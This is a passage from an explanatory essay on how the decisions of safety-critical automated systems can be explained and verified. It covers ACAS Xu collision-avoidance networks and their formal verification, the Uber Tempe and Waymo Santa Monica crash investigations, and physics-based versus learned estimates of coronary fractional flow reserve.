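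The system waits when the intruder is level because the intruder has an even chance of drifting to one side within a second, and the system can then order a move away from it. Descending at once would reduce the later costs by only 0.81, which is less than the cost of the advisory itself. Katz, Moss and colleagues found the same gap in advisories in a simplified version of ACAS X with three actions, and explained it in the same way. They also found a second gap just before impact, where the system gives no advisory because neither climbing nor descending would prevent the collision. So "no advisory" can mean that there is no danger, that it is better to wait, or that it is too late, and the pilot cannot tell which from the output.

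The toy model has only a few premises, and we can calculate exactly how changing one would change the decision. If a collision cost 200 instead of 100, the system would order a manoeuvre with four seconds left, because the expected cost would be 3.14, against 3.34 for waiting. Working this out requires recalculating every row, whereas the braking formula needed only one substitution. The costs are also harder to justify than a braking rate, because no one can measure how many needless alerts are as bad as one collision. ACAS X's designers tune the costs until the system strikes an acceptable balance.

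This model is based on physics and its deduction is explicit, but the deduction is not a simple explanation. Each entry in the table depends on the entries for later moments, which depend on others in turn, and the real table has millions of entries.

Researchers who build shields, which are guards that block a learned system's unsafe actions, have the same problem. They often compute a shield from an explicit model in much the same way. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting tables as almost as hard to understand as the learned systems they guard. The paper's method explains a shield's decision with three small trees. In one example, a vehicle is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and someone asks why the vehicle may not keep its speed.

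1. The first tree classifies the situation as critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away, so some actions are unsafe.
2. The second permits only braking because the distance is less than 5 metres.
3. The third follows the consequences of keeping the speed. The vehicle would reach position 5, and even if it then braked, it would hit the obstacle within two steps.

For a simulated three-lane motorway, the shield's table has 232,216 entries, and a single tree representing it has 555 nodes. In the layered version, the first tree has 57 nodes and the second about 45 on average. These trees are small partly because the researchers supplied useful quantities, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle. Rieder and colleagues measured the trees' size but have not tested whether people understand them. Still, an account of what would happen next is probably more useful to a pilot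 than a comparison of costs.

### From the table to the networks

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, started with an ACAS Xu table that covered 120 million states. The table held a score for each of the five advisories in every state, or 600 million numbers, and took up more than 2 gigabytes even after engineers had reduced its size by a factor of 180. The researchers wanted a version smaller than 120 megabytes so that it would fit on older certified aircraft computers.

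The researchers trained a network to reproduce the table's scores. Minimising squared error did not work well, because the best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores, and a tiny error can reverse their order. The network reproduced only 72–74% of the table's turning advisories. Penalising errors more heavily when they favoured the wrong advisory raised this to 90–94%. Over all states, including the many that need no turn, the network chose a different advisory from the table in about 2% of cases. It needed only 2.4 megabytes, but took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory.

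To speed it up, they replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and outputs five scores. The networks in the 2018 paper each have six hidden layers of 45 units, for a total of 270. Those that most later researchers have analysed each have six hidden layers of 50 units, for a total of 300. Both sets are research prototypes.

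In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had a near mid-air collision in 1.451 of every 10,000, compared with 1.472 for the table. The networks reversed their advice slightly more often. Julian and colleagues attribute the cases where the networks did better to the way their scores change gradually between stored states, whereas the table uses the nearest stored state.

The networks' advice can therefore be explained indirectly, because it usually matches the table's advice, which minimises the expected cost. After an incident, an investigator with the full table could look up the same state and check whether the table gave the same advice as the network. If it did, the costs would justify the advice, though they would not show how the network arrived at it. Otherwise, the cost model would not help explain the decision.

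*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that keep this explanation available for every stored state. They combine a network with a small table of the inputs it gets wrong, and check the table first. For simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS Xu and Xa, the networks handled at least 97% of the states correctly and the small tables corrected the rest. The combination was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal advice, and more than ten times smaller for vertical advice. It gives the same advice as the original table at every grid point, but agreement between grid points is unproven.

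### What can be proved about the networks

Simulations can test millions of encounters but not every possible input, because the networks accept a continuous range. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that a computer can prove some statements about all the inputs in a range. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. If we know which units output zero, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities that standard methods can solve. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, which is far too many to try. The Reluplex program delays choosing whether each unit is on or off for as long as it can, and fixing about a tenth of the units is often enough to determine the rest.

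The researchers tested ten properties, each on one or more of the 45 networks. For 42 networks, they proved two properties that together rule out "clear of conflict" advice in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead. Another property, about slow and distant intruders, held for 41 networks, but Reluplex ran out of time on the other four. This took about 110 hours of computing. In one network, Reluplex found an input that produced advice inconsistent with the table, confirming a fault that had also appeared in simulations.

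The researchers also found that 35 networks could rate "clear of conflict" as the worst option when the intruder was slow and far away. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, and the researchers decided that this behaviour was acceptable. A proof or counterexample can establish how a network behaves, but people still have to judge whether that behaviour is acceptable.

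Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that checking such properties is NP-complete. No known method solves every case in polynomial time, although many individual cases are manageable. Verification programs have become much faster. ACAS Xu is still one of the tests in the annual competition that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, now with 186 problems and a limit of about two minutes each. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) computes upper and lower bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network will violate a property.

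Each of these proofs covers a single piece of advice, but avoiding a collision takes a series of advisories, with the aircraft moving in between. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole process by working backwards from near collisions to see how the aircraft could have reached them. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly and an intruder that flies in a straight line. Even so, their program usually found a near collision in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster intruder behind it when the networks' advice turned it back towards that path.

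In another case, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision. At that moment the intruder was directly behind the aircraft, where the angle to it jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. The two angles mean the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. If they are right, this failure of a learned system has a short explanation, which engineers could check by encoding the angle differently and repeating the encounter. They could also run the same encounter with the original table to see whether compressing it into the network introduced the fault.

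Complete proofs of safety exist only for narrower cases. Bak and Tran produced one for a version that rounds its inputs to a grid, with the aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) provides proofs for two simplified open-source systems.

### Sufficient reasons

The same kind of proof can help explain an individual output by showing that certain input values fix it, whatever the remaining inputs are. Such a set of values is called a sufficient reason. Feature attribution does not guarantee that the inputs it identifies fix the output.

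Consider a toy network with three inputs, each 0 or 1. Let x₁ be 1 if the intruder is close, x₂ be 1 if it is getting closer, and x₃ be 1 if the last advisory was a turn. The network has two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − 2)

The network's output is h₁ − h₂, where 1 means "turn" and 0 means "clear of conflict". If all three inputs are 1, then h₁ is 3 and h₂ is 2, so the output is 1 and the advice is to turn.

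To find a sufficient reason, we start with all three inputs and try dropping them one at a time. With x₃ fixed at 1, the sum x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ is at least 2 and the output is 1, whatever x₁ and x₂ are. We can therefore drop both, which leaves "the last advisory was a turn" as a sufficient reason. If we try x₃ first instead, we can drop it, because x₁ and x₂ already make the sum 2. We then have to keep both, because fixing only one could leave the sum at 1, so the sufficient reason is "the intruder is close and getting closer".

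Both reasons are minimal, meaning that nothing can be removed from either, but only the first is the smallest possible. The first is also less reassuring because it shows that the network would repeat a turn even with no intruder nearby.

The dropping procedure needs only one check per input, but for a neural network each check is a verification problem like those Reluplex solves. Finding the smallest reason is harder still. In the toy network, the output changes only if x₃ and at least one of the other two inputs become 0. A sufficient reason must block each of these changes, so it must contain at least one of x₁ and x₃, and at least one of x₂ and x₃. Choosing the fewest items that include at least one from every group is an NP-hard problem called minimum hitting set. Three inputs have only eight subsets, so it is feasible to try them all, but an image of 784 pixels has about 10²³⁶ subsets.

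*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) proves that some kinds of explanation are hard to compute even for readable models, such as decision trees and rule lists, where all of the logic is visible. It also identifies manageable cases, for example when the explanation or some part of the model is known to be small.

### Hard to find, or too long to use

For years, programs could compute verified reasons only for networks with tens of hidden units or few inputs. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, computed them for a network with about 230,000 units that recognises handwritten digits. They used a weaker definition of a reason, which lets the pixels outside it change only by a limited amount. Even then, the standard kind of reason covered so much of the image that they considered it too large to be meaningful.

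The program may have missed a shorter reason, because when a check runs out of time, it has to keep the input in case it matters. In a nine-input example based on breast cancer data, the reason contained three inputs. The program had found a change that altered the output for one of them, but the checks on the other two had timed out, so those two may not have belonged in the reason. De Palma and colleagues therefore label such inputs as unknown, separately from those shown to matter. Faster checks would leave fewer inputs unknown.

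The other possibility is that no short reason exists. For example, if a network outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, changing any single input changes the output, so the only sufficient reason is the complete list of input values. Finding that list requires no search, but with 784 inputs it is too long for anyone to use, and a faster computer would not shorten it.

Asking a narrower question may help in that case. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) use the example of a network recognising a stop sign. A full sufficient reason has to rule out every other sign, including "no passing", which is the easiest to mistake for a stop sign, though that mistake is fairly harmless. They consider only the dangerous confusion with a 60 km/h sign. Their method finds the pixels that matter most for that confusion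 and proves that the network will still favour "stop" over "60" if those pixels change by a set amount. The guarantee covers only that mistake and doesn't explain everything behind the output.

Reasons for an ACAS Xu network's advice are short, since they can contain at most five inputs. But a reason that lists the exact distance, angles and speeds only describes the encounter again. Reluplex proved a more informative property of one of the networks, which always advises a strong right turn if the intruder is near and approaching from the left. The proof took more than five hours, but it covers every such encounter, so an engineer can give the property as the reason for the advice in any of them. The engineer would still need the model of motion and its penalties to explain why turning right is a good idea.

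## The 2018 Tempe crash: what investigators could and could not explain

The ACAS Xu networks receive distances, angles and speeds that other equipment has already worked out. A self-driving car has to work out such information itself, using perception, the part of the system that turns sensor readings into descriptions such as "a pedestrian, 40 metres ahead". On the night of 18 March 2018, perception failed in a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. The car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

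Uber gave the car's recordings to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash to the tenth of a second. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 20 m/s (45 mph) in the right-hand lane of a dry, lit road. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over if something went wrong.

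### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 19.8 m/s | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | 19.9 m/s | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | 20.0 m/s | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | 20.0 m/s | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 20.0 m/s | switches between vehicle and other | switches between standing still and the left lane |
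| 2.6 | 19.9 m/s | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | 19.9 m/s | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 19.6 m/s | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 19.3 m/s | bicycle | in the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 18.1 m/s | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The label "other" meant an unknown object. The car's first label for the woman came from radar and the rest from lidar, and none was "pedestrian". At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds, it no longer had room. It did nothing for a second, then sounded an alarm and hit her at 17.4 m/s (39 mph).

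Uber's design rules and mechanics, together with the labels the car recorded, explain every predicted path and what the car did next. Nobody has deduced the labels themselves from anything.

### What the rules and mechanics explain

After labelling an object, the software predicted its path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for that label. It normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of following that lane. It gave an object labelled "other" no goal and treated it as standing still. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions.

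At 5.2 seconds before impact, the software changed the woman's label to "other", which left her with no tracking history and no assigned goal. At 4.2 seconds it relabeled her as a vehicle, again without a history. By 3.9 seconds it had tracked her under that label long enough to predict her path, but it expected a vehicle to drive along its lane, not across it. The software made the same error after relabeling her as a bicycle, starting without a history at 2.6 seconds and predicting travel along the lane at 2.5 seconds.

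The system might have predicted the collision if it had kept the pedestrian's earlier positions. Judging from her starting point and the lane widths, she walked about 9 metres in 5.6 seconds, or 1.6 m/s. A straight line through her first few positions would have put her in the car's lane at about the moment the car arrived.

The car also had plenty of room to stop. Radar first detected her when she was 350 feet (107 metres) away. The software limited braking to 7 m/s², and a car braking steadily at that rate from 19.8 m/s stops in 19.8²/(2 × 7), or 28 metres. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to reach. That raises the stopping distance to about 41 metres, which leaves 66 metres to spare.

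At the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact with 1.2 seconds left. It needed 27 metres to stop at a steady 7 m/s², and about 40 with the gradual build-up of braking. Uber classed a situation as an emergency if it required more braking than its limits allowed, and in an emergency the software delayed braking for one second. During that second, the software could check the hazard and the safety driver could take over. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the car sounded the alarm and planned to slow down gently. The car had already slowed a little, but only because it was going to turn right at the next junction.

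The delay alone made little difference. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within the same limits, it would still have hit her at about 15.5 m/s. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and let braking build up four times as fast. With both changes, the impact speed would have been about 10 m/s.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes were not designed to prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk with its braking system on, assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph (4.5 m/s) in the other three.

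An attentive safety driver could probably have prevented the crash too. The road straightened 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was 74 metres away, and the NTSB calculates that a driver who started braking fully within 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. The agency seems to have subtracted the roughly 2 seconds that a full stop takes from the 3.9 available. That makes the limit too short, because a car braking steadily to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover at constant speed in the same time. At the 9 m/s² that police thought the car could reach on that road, it would have stopped in 22 metres. The other 52 metres would have given the driver 2.6 seconds to start braking. Anyone who has the speeds and the braking rate can find and correct a step like this.

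The driver was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, Arizona's weak oversight and Uber's poor safety practices. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one five months before the crash, and it rarely checked the video of its drivers, although people are bad at watching a machine that seldom fails.

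### Labels without reasons

None of this explains why the classifier, the part of perception that assigns labels, chose "vehicle", then "other", then "bicycle". "Bicycle" makes some sense because she was pushing one, and "vehicle" might too because she was in the road, but these are guesses. A faithful explanation would have to show what in the sensor readings led to each label, and why the label changed several times in about a second while she kept walking.

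The NTSB gives two explanations for why the classifier never chose "pedestrian". One is that the victim was away from a crosswalk and Uber's design did not allow for jaywalkers. But by the agency's own description, this gap affected the goals the software assigned to pedestrians, not the labels it gave objects. The software could recognise pedestrians away from crosswalks, and could predict that they would cross if it tracked them steadily. The other explanation is that identifying objects is hard for any automated system, which is true but would explain any wrong label equally well.

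Uber replayed the crash in simulation with software from September 2018. The newer version labelled her a pedestrian from 88 metres away and braked in time. This is good evidence that the software had improved, at least for this scene, but it doesn't show what was wrong with the old classifier.

### Why nobody can write the premises

A stopping distance follows from two premises, a speed and a braking rate. Nobody has managed to write a complete list of premises for "pedestrian", which is why engineers train classifiers. A definition might begin with an upright object between 1 and 2 metres tall, less than a metre wide and moving at walking pace. That would exclude the woman in Tempe, who was too wide because a bicycle seen from the side is about 1.7 metres long. It would also exclude a person waiting at the kerb, who isn't moving, and a toddler, who is too short. Even with exceptions for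 these cases, "upright object" would still need a definition in terms of pixels or laser returns, which change with distance, clothing, posture and whatever is standing in front.

A trained classifier adds up a very large number of weak clues. In a toy version, an image has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each brightness by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and labels the image "pedestrian" if the total is above zero. If an image scores −0.5, the full explanation of why it didn't get the label is a list of 10,000 contributions. No single pixel decides the result, because changing one from black to white moves the total by only 0.01. In a real network, the effect of each pixel also depends on the others.

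The weights depend on the whole training set, as does the line fitted to the falling stones. Removing the 5-metre drop from the table would change the line's prediction for a 22-metre fall from 2.13 seconds to 2.11, though a stone dropped from 5 metres has no effect on one dropped from 22. Similarly, a classifier's output for a woman with a bicycle depends on all the lorries, hedges and cyclists in its training data.

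An engineer who suspected that Uber's training data contained too few people pushing bicycles at night could add such examples, retrain the classifier and replay the crash. If the retrained classifier labeled the pedestrian correctly, that would support the suspicion and suggest a repair. But it wouldn't explain why the old classifier switched to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact rather than 3.

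### Adversarial examples

If classifiers rely on many weak clues, nudging all the clues at once should be able to change a label. In the toy version, we can brighten every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and darken every other pixel by the same amount. Each change adds only 0.0001 to the score, but 10,000 of them add 1. The score rises from −0.5 to 0.5 and the label becomes "pedestrian", though the image looks the same to a person. Researchers call an input altered like this an adversarial example.

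Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that real networks have this weakness. Changes that people could hardly see made a network mislabel images, and a second network trained on different data often mislabeled the same altered images. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that the cause was the same as in the toy version, where many tiny changes add up. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier labeled it a 45 mph speed limit sign in about 85% of the frames they filmed from a moving car. Lidar-based detectors can fail in a similar way. In 2020 James Tu and colleagues, several of them from Uber's self-driving group, designed an object that hid a car from these detectors 80% of the time when placed on its roof.

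In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the imperceptible clues do help predict an image's class. They altered training images until a network assigned each one to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the images to match. To a person, the new labels looked wrong, such as "cat" on a picture of a dog. Yet a new network trained only on these images correctly labelled 63% of ordinary test images, compared with 10% for guessing. A faithful explanation of a label may therefore have to mention these clues, which would make it meaningless to the person reading it.

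Defences have since improved. The main one is to include adversarial examples in training. On a standard set of small photographs, the best classifiers get nearly all ordinary images right, and in 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% on images altered within a set limit. They estimated that people would reach at most about 90%, because some alterations within the limit change what the picture shows. Verification programs like those used on ACAS Xu can also prove, for some networks and one image at a time, that no alteration below a given size changes the label. A proof for every possible image of a pedestrian would be harder, because it would first need a definition of "pedestrian" in pixels.

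Nobody tampered with anything in Tempe, so adversarial examples don't explain those labels. They are evidence of the kind of clue a classifier can depend on, and of how unreliable a plausible guess about the cause is until someone tests it.

### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to preliminary facts in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane at about 8:30 a.m. The girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph (7.6 m/s), braked but hit her. She reported minor injuries. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier.

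NHTSA opened a separate investigation with the notice *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The notice describes the SUV as double-parked, but NTSB places it in the queue, based on video. In March, NTSB was still investigating every aspect of the crash.

This time perception seems to have worked. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company adds that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

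That comparison depends heavily on reaction time. A car braking at a steady 8 m/s² needs 3.2 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph and 1.2 metres to slow from 17 to 14. If both drivers brake equally hard, the human starts braking 2 metres later, or about a quarter of a second at that speed. A human who reacted a tenth of a second sooner than that would have hit her at about 12 mph, and one who reacted a tenth of a second later at about 16. The Robot Report noted that the 14 mph figure was difficult to verify because Waymo had not released a video. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, called on the company to share one.

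Waymo's post does not name the model, but the company has a reference model called NIEON, which represents an unimpaired driver with "eyes on the conflict". Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, acknowledge that no human population drives this well, because everyone looks away from the road sometimes. The model can also try braking, swerving left and swerving right, and use whichever works best. In Waymo's reconstructions of fatal crashes, it reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when it replaced the driver responding to someone else's mistake. It is therefore a demanding standard, although Kusano and colleagues note that parts of it rely on expert judgement.

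One such part is probably the moment from which response time is measured. According to *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), NIEON's response time is based on the idea that drivers begin to respond when they see surprising evidence of a conflict, and act as that evidence builds up. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) explains that the model then brakes with steadily increasing force up to a maximum. But what surprises drivers depends on what they were expecting, and a driver passing a school at drop-off time might well expect a child to run out.

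In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman makes the main objection to the 14 mph claim. He takes the claim to be based on a model like NIEON and argues that such models cover only what happens once the child is visible, not whether the car should already have slowed down. Koopman, who also helped find the flaw in the following-distance formula, would compare the car with a careful and competent driver who adjusts to the risks in view.

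Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the distance in which the car slowed from 17 to 6 mph would have been enough to stop it from √(17² − 6²), or 15.9 mph, whatever the braking rate. If the car had been going just over 1 mph slower and had started braking at the same spot, it would have stopped before reaching her. It would also have arrived slightly later, after she had moved.

The car's speed of 17 mph still needs explaining. NHTSA plans to examine how Waymo intends its system to behave near schools, and whether the car exercised appropriate caution. If a written rule set the speed, investigators can quote and criticise the rule, as they did with Uber's one-second delay, but if a learned component set it, they may have only a recorded number, like the labels recorded in Tempe.

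### Finding causes without opening the network

Investigators can experiment on a system even when they can't interpret its internal workings. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) treat the whole system as a black box and run it repeatedly in a simulator. In their example, a neural network steers a car along a track and crashes into one of several numbered obstacles. They remove some of the obstacles, run the simulation again and check whether the same crash happens.

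To reproduce a crash, they start with an empty track and look for a minimal set of obstacles that brings the crash back. They call this a sufficient explanation, and it resembles a sufficient reason for a network's output, with obstacles in place of input values. To prevent the crash, they start with the full scene and look for a minimal set of obstacles whose removal changes the outcome, which is a necessary explanation.

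Knowing which obstacles were sufficient for a crash may not show how to prevent it. In the example, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are sufficient. An engineer who knew only this might have moved obstacle 3 and considered the problem solved, but the crash would still happen because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also sufficient. Removing obstacles 1 and 3 together would prevent it.

Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, so Yaacov and colleagues use an approximation based on each obstacle's degree of responsibility. In the standard definition, this is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before that obstacle determines the outcome. Obstacle 3 has a responsibility of ½ because obstacle 1 must also be removed. In their tests, the approach avoided failures more often and with less computing than earlier methods, which search for a similar scene in which the system succeeds.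 But a changed outcome isn't always better, because the definition also counts a crash into a different obstacle as a change.

Investigators could replay the Tempe scene in a simulator without the bicycle, or with a crosswalk added. If the old classifier then labelled the woman a pedestrian, they would have a tested cause instead of a guess, though they still couldn't explain how the lidar returns produced the label. The test's reliability would depend on how accurately the simulator predicted what the lidar would have measured from a woman walking alone.

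The method also assumes that removing one thing leaves everything else where it was. That is reasonable for obstacles on a track, but in Santa Monica, if the SUV had not been in the queue, the vehicle behind it would have pulled further forward, and the girl might have crossed at a different place.

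## Blood flow in a narrowed coronary artery: fluid mechanics against learned estimates

In the Uber case, mechanics explained the car's stopping distance, while a learned classifier produced its labels. In cardiology, physics-based and learned models do the same job. Both use a patient's scan to estimate how much a narrowed artery restricts the blood supply to the heart, so we can compare explanations of the same quantity.

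A patient has chest pain, and a CT scan, a three-dimensional X-ray, shows a narrowing in one of the coronary arteries, which supply the heart muscle. Doctors have to decide whether to send the patient for invasive catheterisation, in which a cardiologist threads a thin tube through an artery in the groin or arm to the heart. If the narrowing is serious, the cardiologist can hold the artery open with a stent, a small mesh tube, but otherwise the patient has gone through the procedure for little benefit.

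How narrow an artery looks is not a reliable guide to how much it restricts blood flow. Fractional flow reserve (FFR) is the pressure beyond a narrowing divided by the pressure before it, and doctors usually treat 0.80 or below as abnormal. In the DeFACTO study, one patient had a 57% narrowing that badly restricted flow, with an FFR of 0.65, while another had a 62% narrowing that did not, with an FFR of 0.86.

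To measure FFR, a cardiologist slides a wire with a pressure sensor past the narrowing and gives a drug, usually adenosine, that fully opens the heart's small vessels. Flow is then roughly proportional to pressure, so an FFR of 0.65 means the artery can deliver about 65% of the blood it would deliver without the narrowing.

The threshold of 0.80 comes from clinical experience and trials. *Review in coronary functional evaluation methods* (Qu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) summarises some of these trials. In the FAME trial, cardiologists who used FFR to choose which narrowings to treat placed 1.9 stents per patient, compared with 2.7 for those who judged by appearance. Within a year, 13.2% of the FFR group had died, had a heart attack or needed another procedure, compared with 18.3% of the other group. After five years the difference was no longer statistically significant. An earlier trial, DEFER,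 used a threshold of 0.75. The threshold is a policy choice, like the braking rates in the following-distance rule, and physics determines only whether a patient's FFR is above or below it.

### A pressure drop worked by hand

Blood loses pressure in a narrowing in two main ways. Some is lost to friction within the blood. For steady flow through a straight tube, this viscous loss is

128μLQ/(πd⁴)

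where μ is the viscosity of blood, L is the length of the narrowing, Q is the flow and d is the diameter. Blood also speeds up to get through the narrowing, and when the artery widens again, the fast jet breaks up into eddies that waste much of its energy. This expansion loss is

½ρ(v_s − v_n)²

where ρ is the density of blood, v_s is its speed in the narrowing and v_n is its speed in the normal artery.

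Our example is an artery that is normally 3 mm wide, with a narrowing 10 mm long. The flow is 1.5 mL/s, and the pressure before the narrowing is 100 mmHg (millimetres of mercury, the usual unit for blood pressure). Blood has a viscosity of about 0.0035 Pa·s and a density of 1,060 kg/m³. For simplicity, we hold the flow fixed however narrow the artery becomes. The following calculation is for a narrowing 1.5 mm wide.

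1. Dividing the flow by the cross-section gives a speed of 0.21 m/s in the normal artery and 0.85 m/s in the narrowing.
2. The viscous loss is 422 pascals, or 3.2 mmHg.
3. The expansion loss is 215 pascals, or 1.6 mmHg.
4. The pressure beyond the narrowing is 100 − 4.8 = 95.2 mmHg, so the FFR is about 0.95.

| Diameter of the narrowing | Viscous loss | Expansion loss | FFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 mm | 3.2 mmHg | 1.6 mmHg | 0.95 |
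| 1.1 mm | 11.0 mmHg | 7.4 mmHg | 0.82 |
| 1.0 mm | 16.0 mmHg | 11.5 mmHg | 0.72 |

Narrowing a 3 mm coronary artery to half its diameter hardly restricts the flow, but when it narrows to a third, the blood loses more than a quarter of its pressure. Viscous loss is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the diameter, so going from 1.5 to 1.0 mm multiplies it by about five. A doctor could also use the formulas to explain that a stent restoring the artery to 3 mm would remove almost all of the pressure loss.

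The fixed flow is also a premise, and it isn't quite true, because a narrowing reduces the flow through it. Suppose we instead fix the resistance of the small vessels downstream at the value that would let through 1.5 mL/s without the narrowing. The flow through the 1 mm narrowing then falls to 1.2 mL/s, and the FFR is about 0.80 instead of 0.72. Assuming a fixed flow was enough on its own to turn a borderline result into a clearly abnormal one, but the assumption was listed among the premises, so anyone could find and replace it.

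### From a CT scan to a simulation

Real coronary arteries curve, taper and branch, so computing FFR from a scan takes more than two formulas. The best-validated product is HeartFlow's, according to *Emerging quantitative CCTA imaging biomarkers for cardiovascular risk stratification* (Mora, Irannejad and colleagues, 2026). HeartFlow's method has four steps.

1. Build the geometry. Software and technicians trace the inner walls of the arteries on the scan to make a three-dimensional model.
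2. Set the boundary conditions, which describe what happens at the edges of the model. The scan shows only the larger arteries, so the model needs values for the pressure and flow coming from the heart and for the resistance of the small vessels downstream.
3. Solve the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's laws and the conservation of mass to a moving fluid. They have no general solution for an artery of arbitrary shape, so a computer divides the artery into a very large number of small pieces and approximates the pressure and velocity in each.
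4. Divide the pressure at each point by the pressure in the aorta, the large artery that feeds the coronary arteries.

The result is a coloured map of FFR along every artery. Nobody could follow the millions of calculations behind it, but a person can state the purpose of each step, and the two hand formulas roughly explain why the pressure drops where it does. In DeFACTO, the simulation gave 0.62 for the artery narrowed by 57% and 0.87 for the one narrowed by 62%, close to the 0.65 and 0.86 that the wire measured.

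*Current State of Computed Tomography Derived Fractional Flow Reserve (FFR-CT)* (Mortada, Buckingham and colleagues, 2026) lists three assumptions behind the boundary conditions: blood flow at rest is proportional to the mass of the heart muscle, the small vessels have less resistance where the artery feeding them is larger, and adenosine opens the small vessels by a predictable amount. Physiologists can test each assumption separately, though a doctor usually can't test them in the patient being treated.

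### Networks trained on simulations

A HeartFlow analysis typically takes one to five hours at an off-site computing centre, according to Mortada and colleagues. In 2016, Itu and colleagues published a much faster alternative, a network trained on simulations. They generated 12,000 artificial coronary trees with narrowings of many shapes and sizes, and computed the FFR at points along them with a simplified flow model. The network learned to predict those values from anatomical measurements such as the artery's radius and the length of a narrowing. Hafez, Awad and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Fractional Flow Reserve Assessment*, note that the artificial arteries gave the network more varied examples than patient data alone could have.

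The flow model is simpler than HeartFlow's because it computes pressure and flow only along the length of each artery. *CT-derived Fractional Flow Reserve* reports that such one-dimensional models give results similar to those from the full three-dimensional equations.

Itu and colleagues tested the network on 125 narrowings in 87 patients. Its results had a correlation of 0.9994 with the simulation's, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The mean difference between them was less than 0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.004. The network took 2.4 seconds per patient, compared with 196 for the simulation. But the network's correlation with FFR measured by wire was only 0.729.

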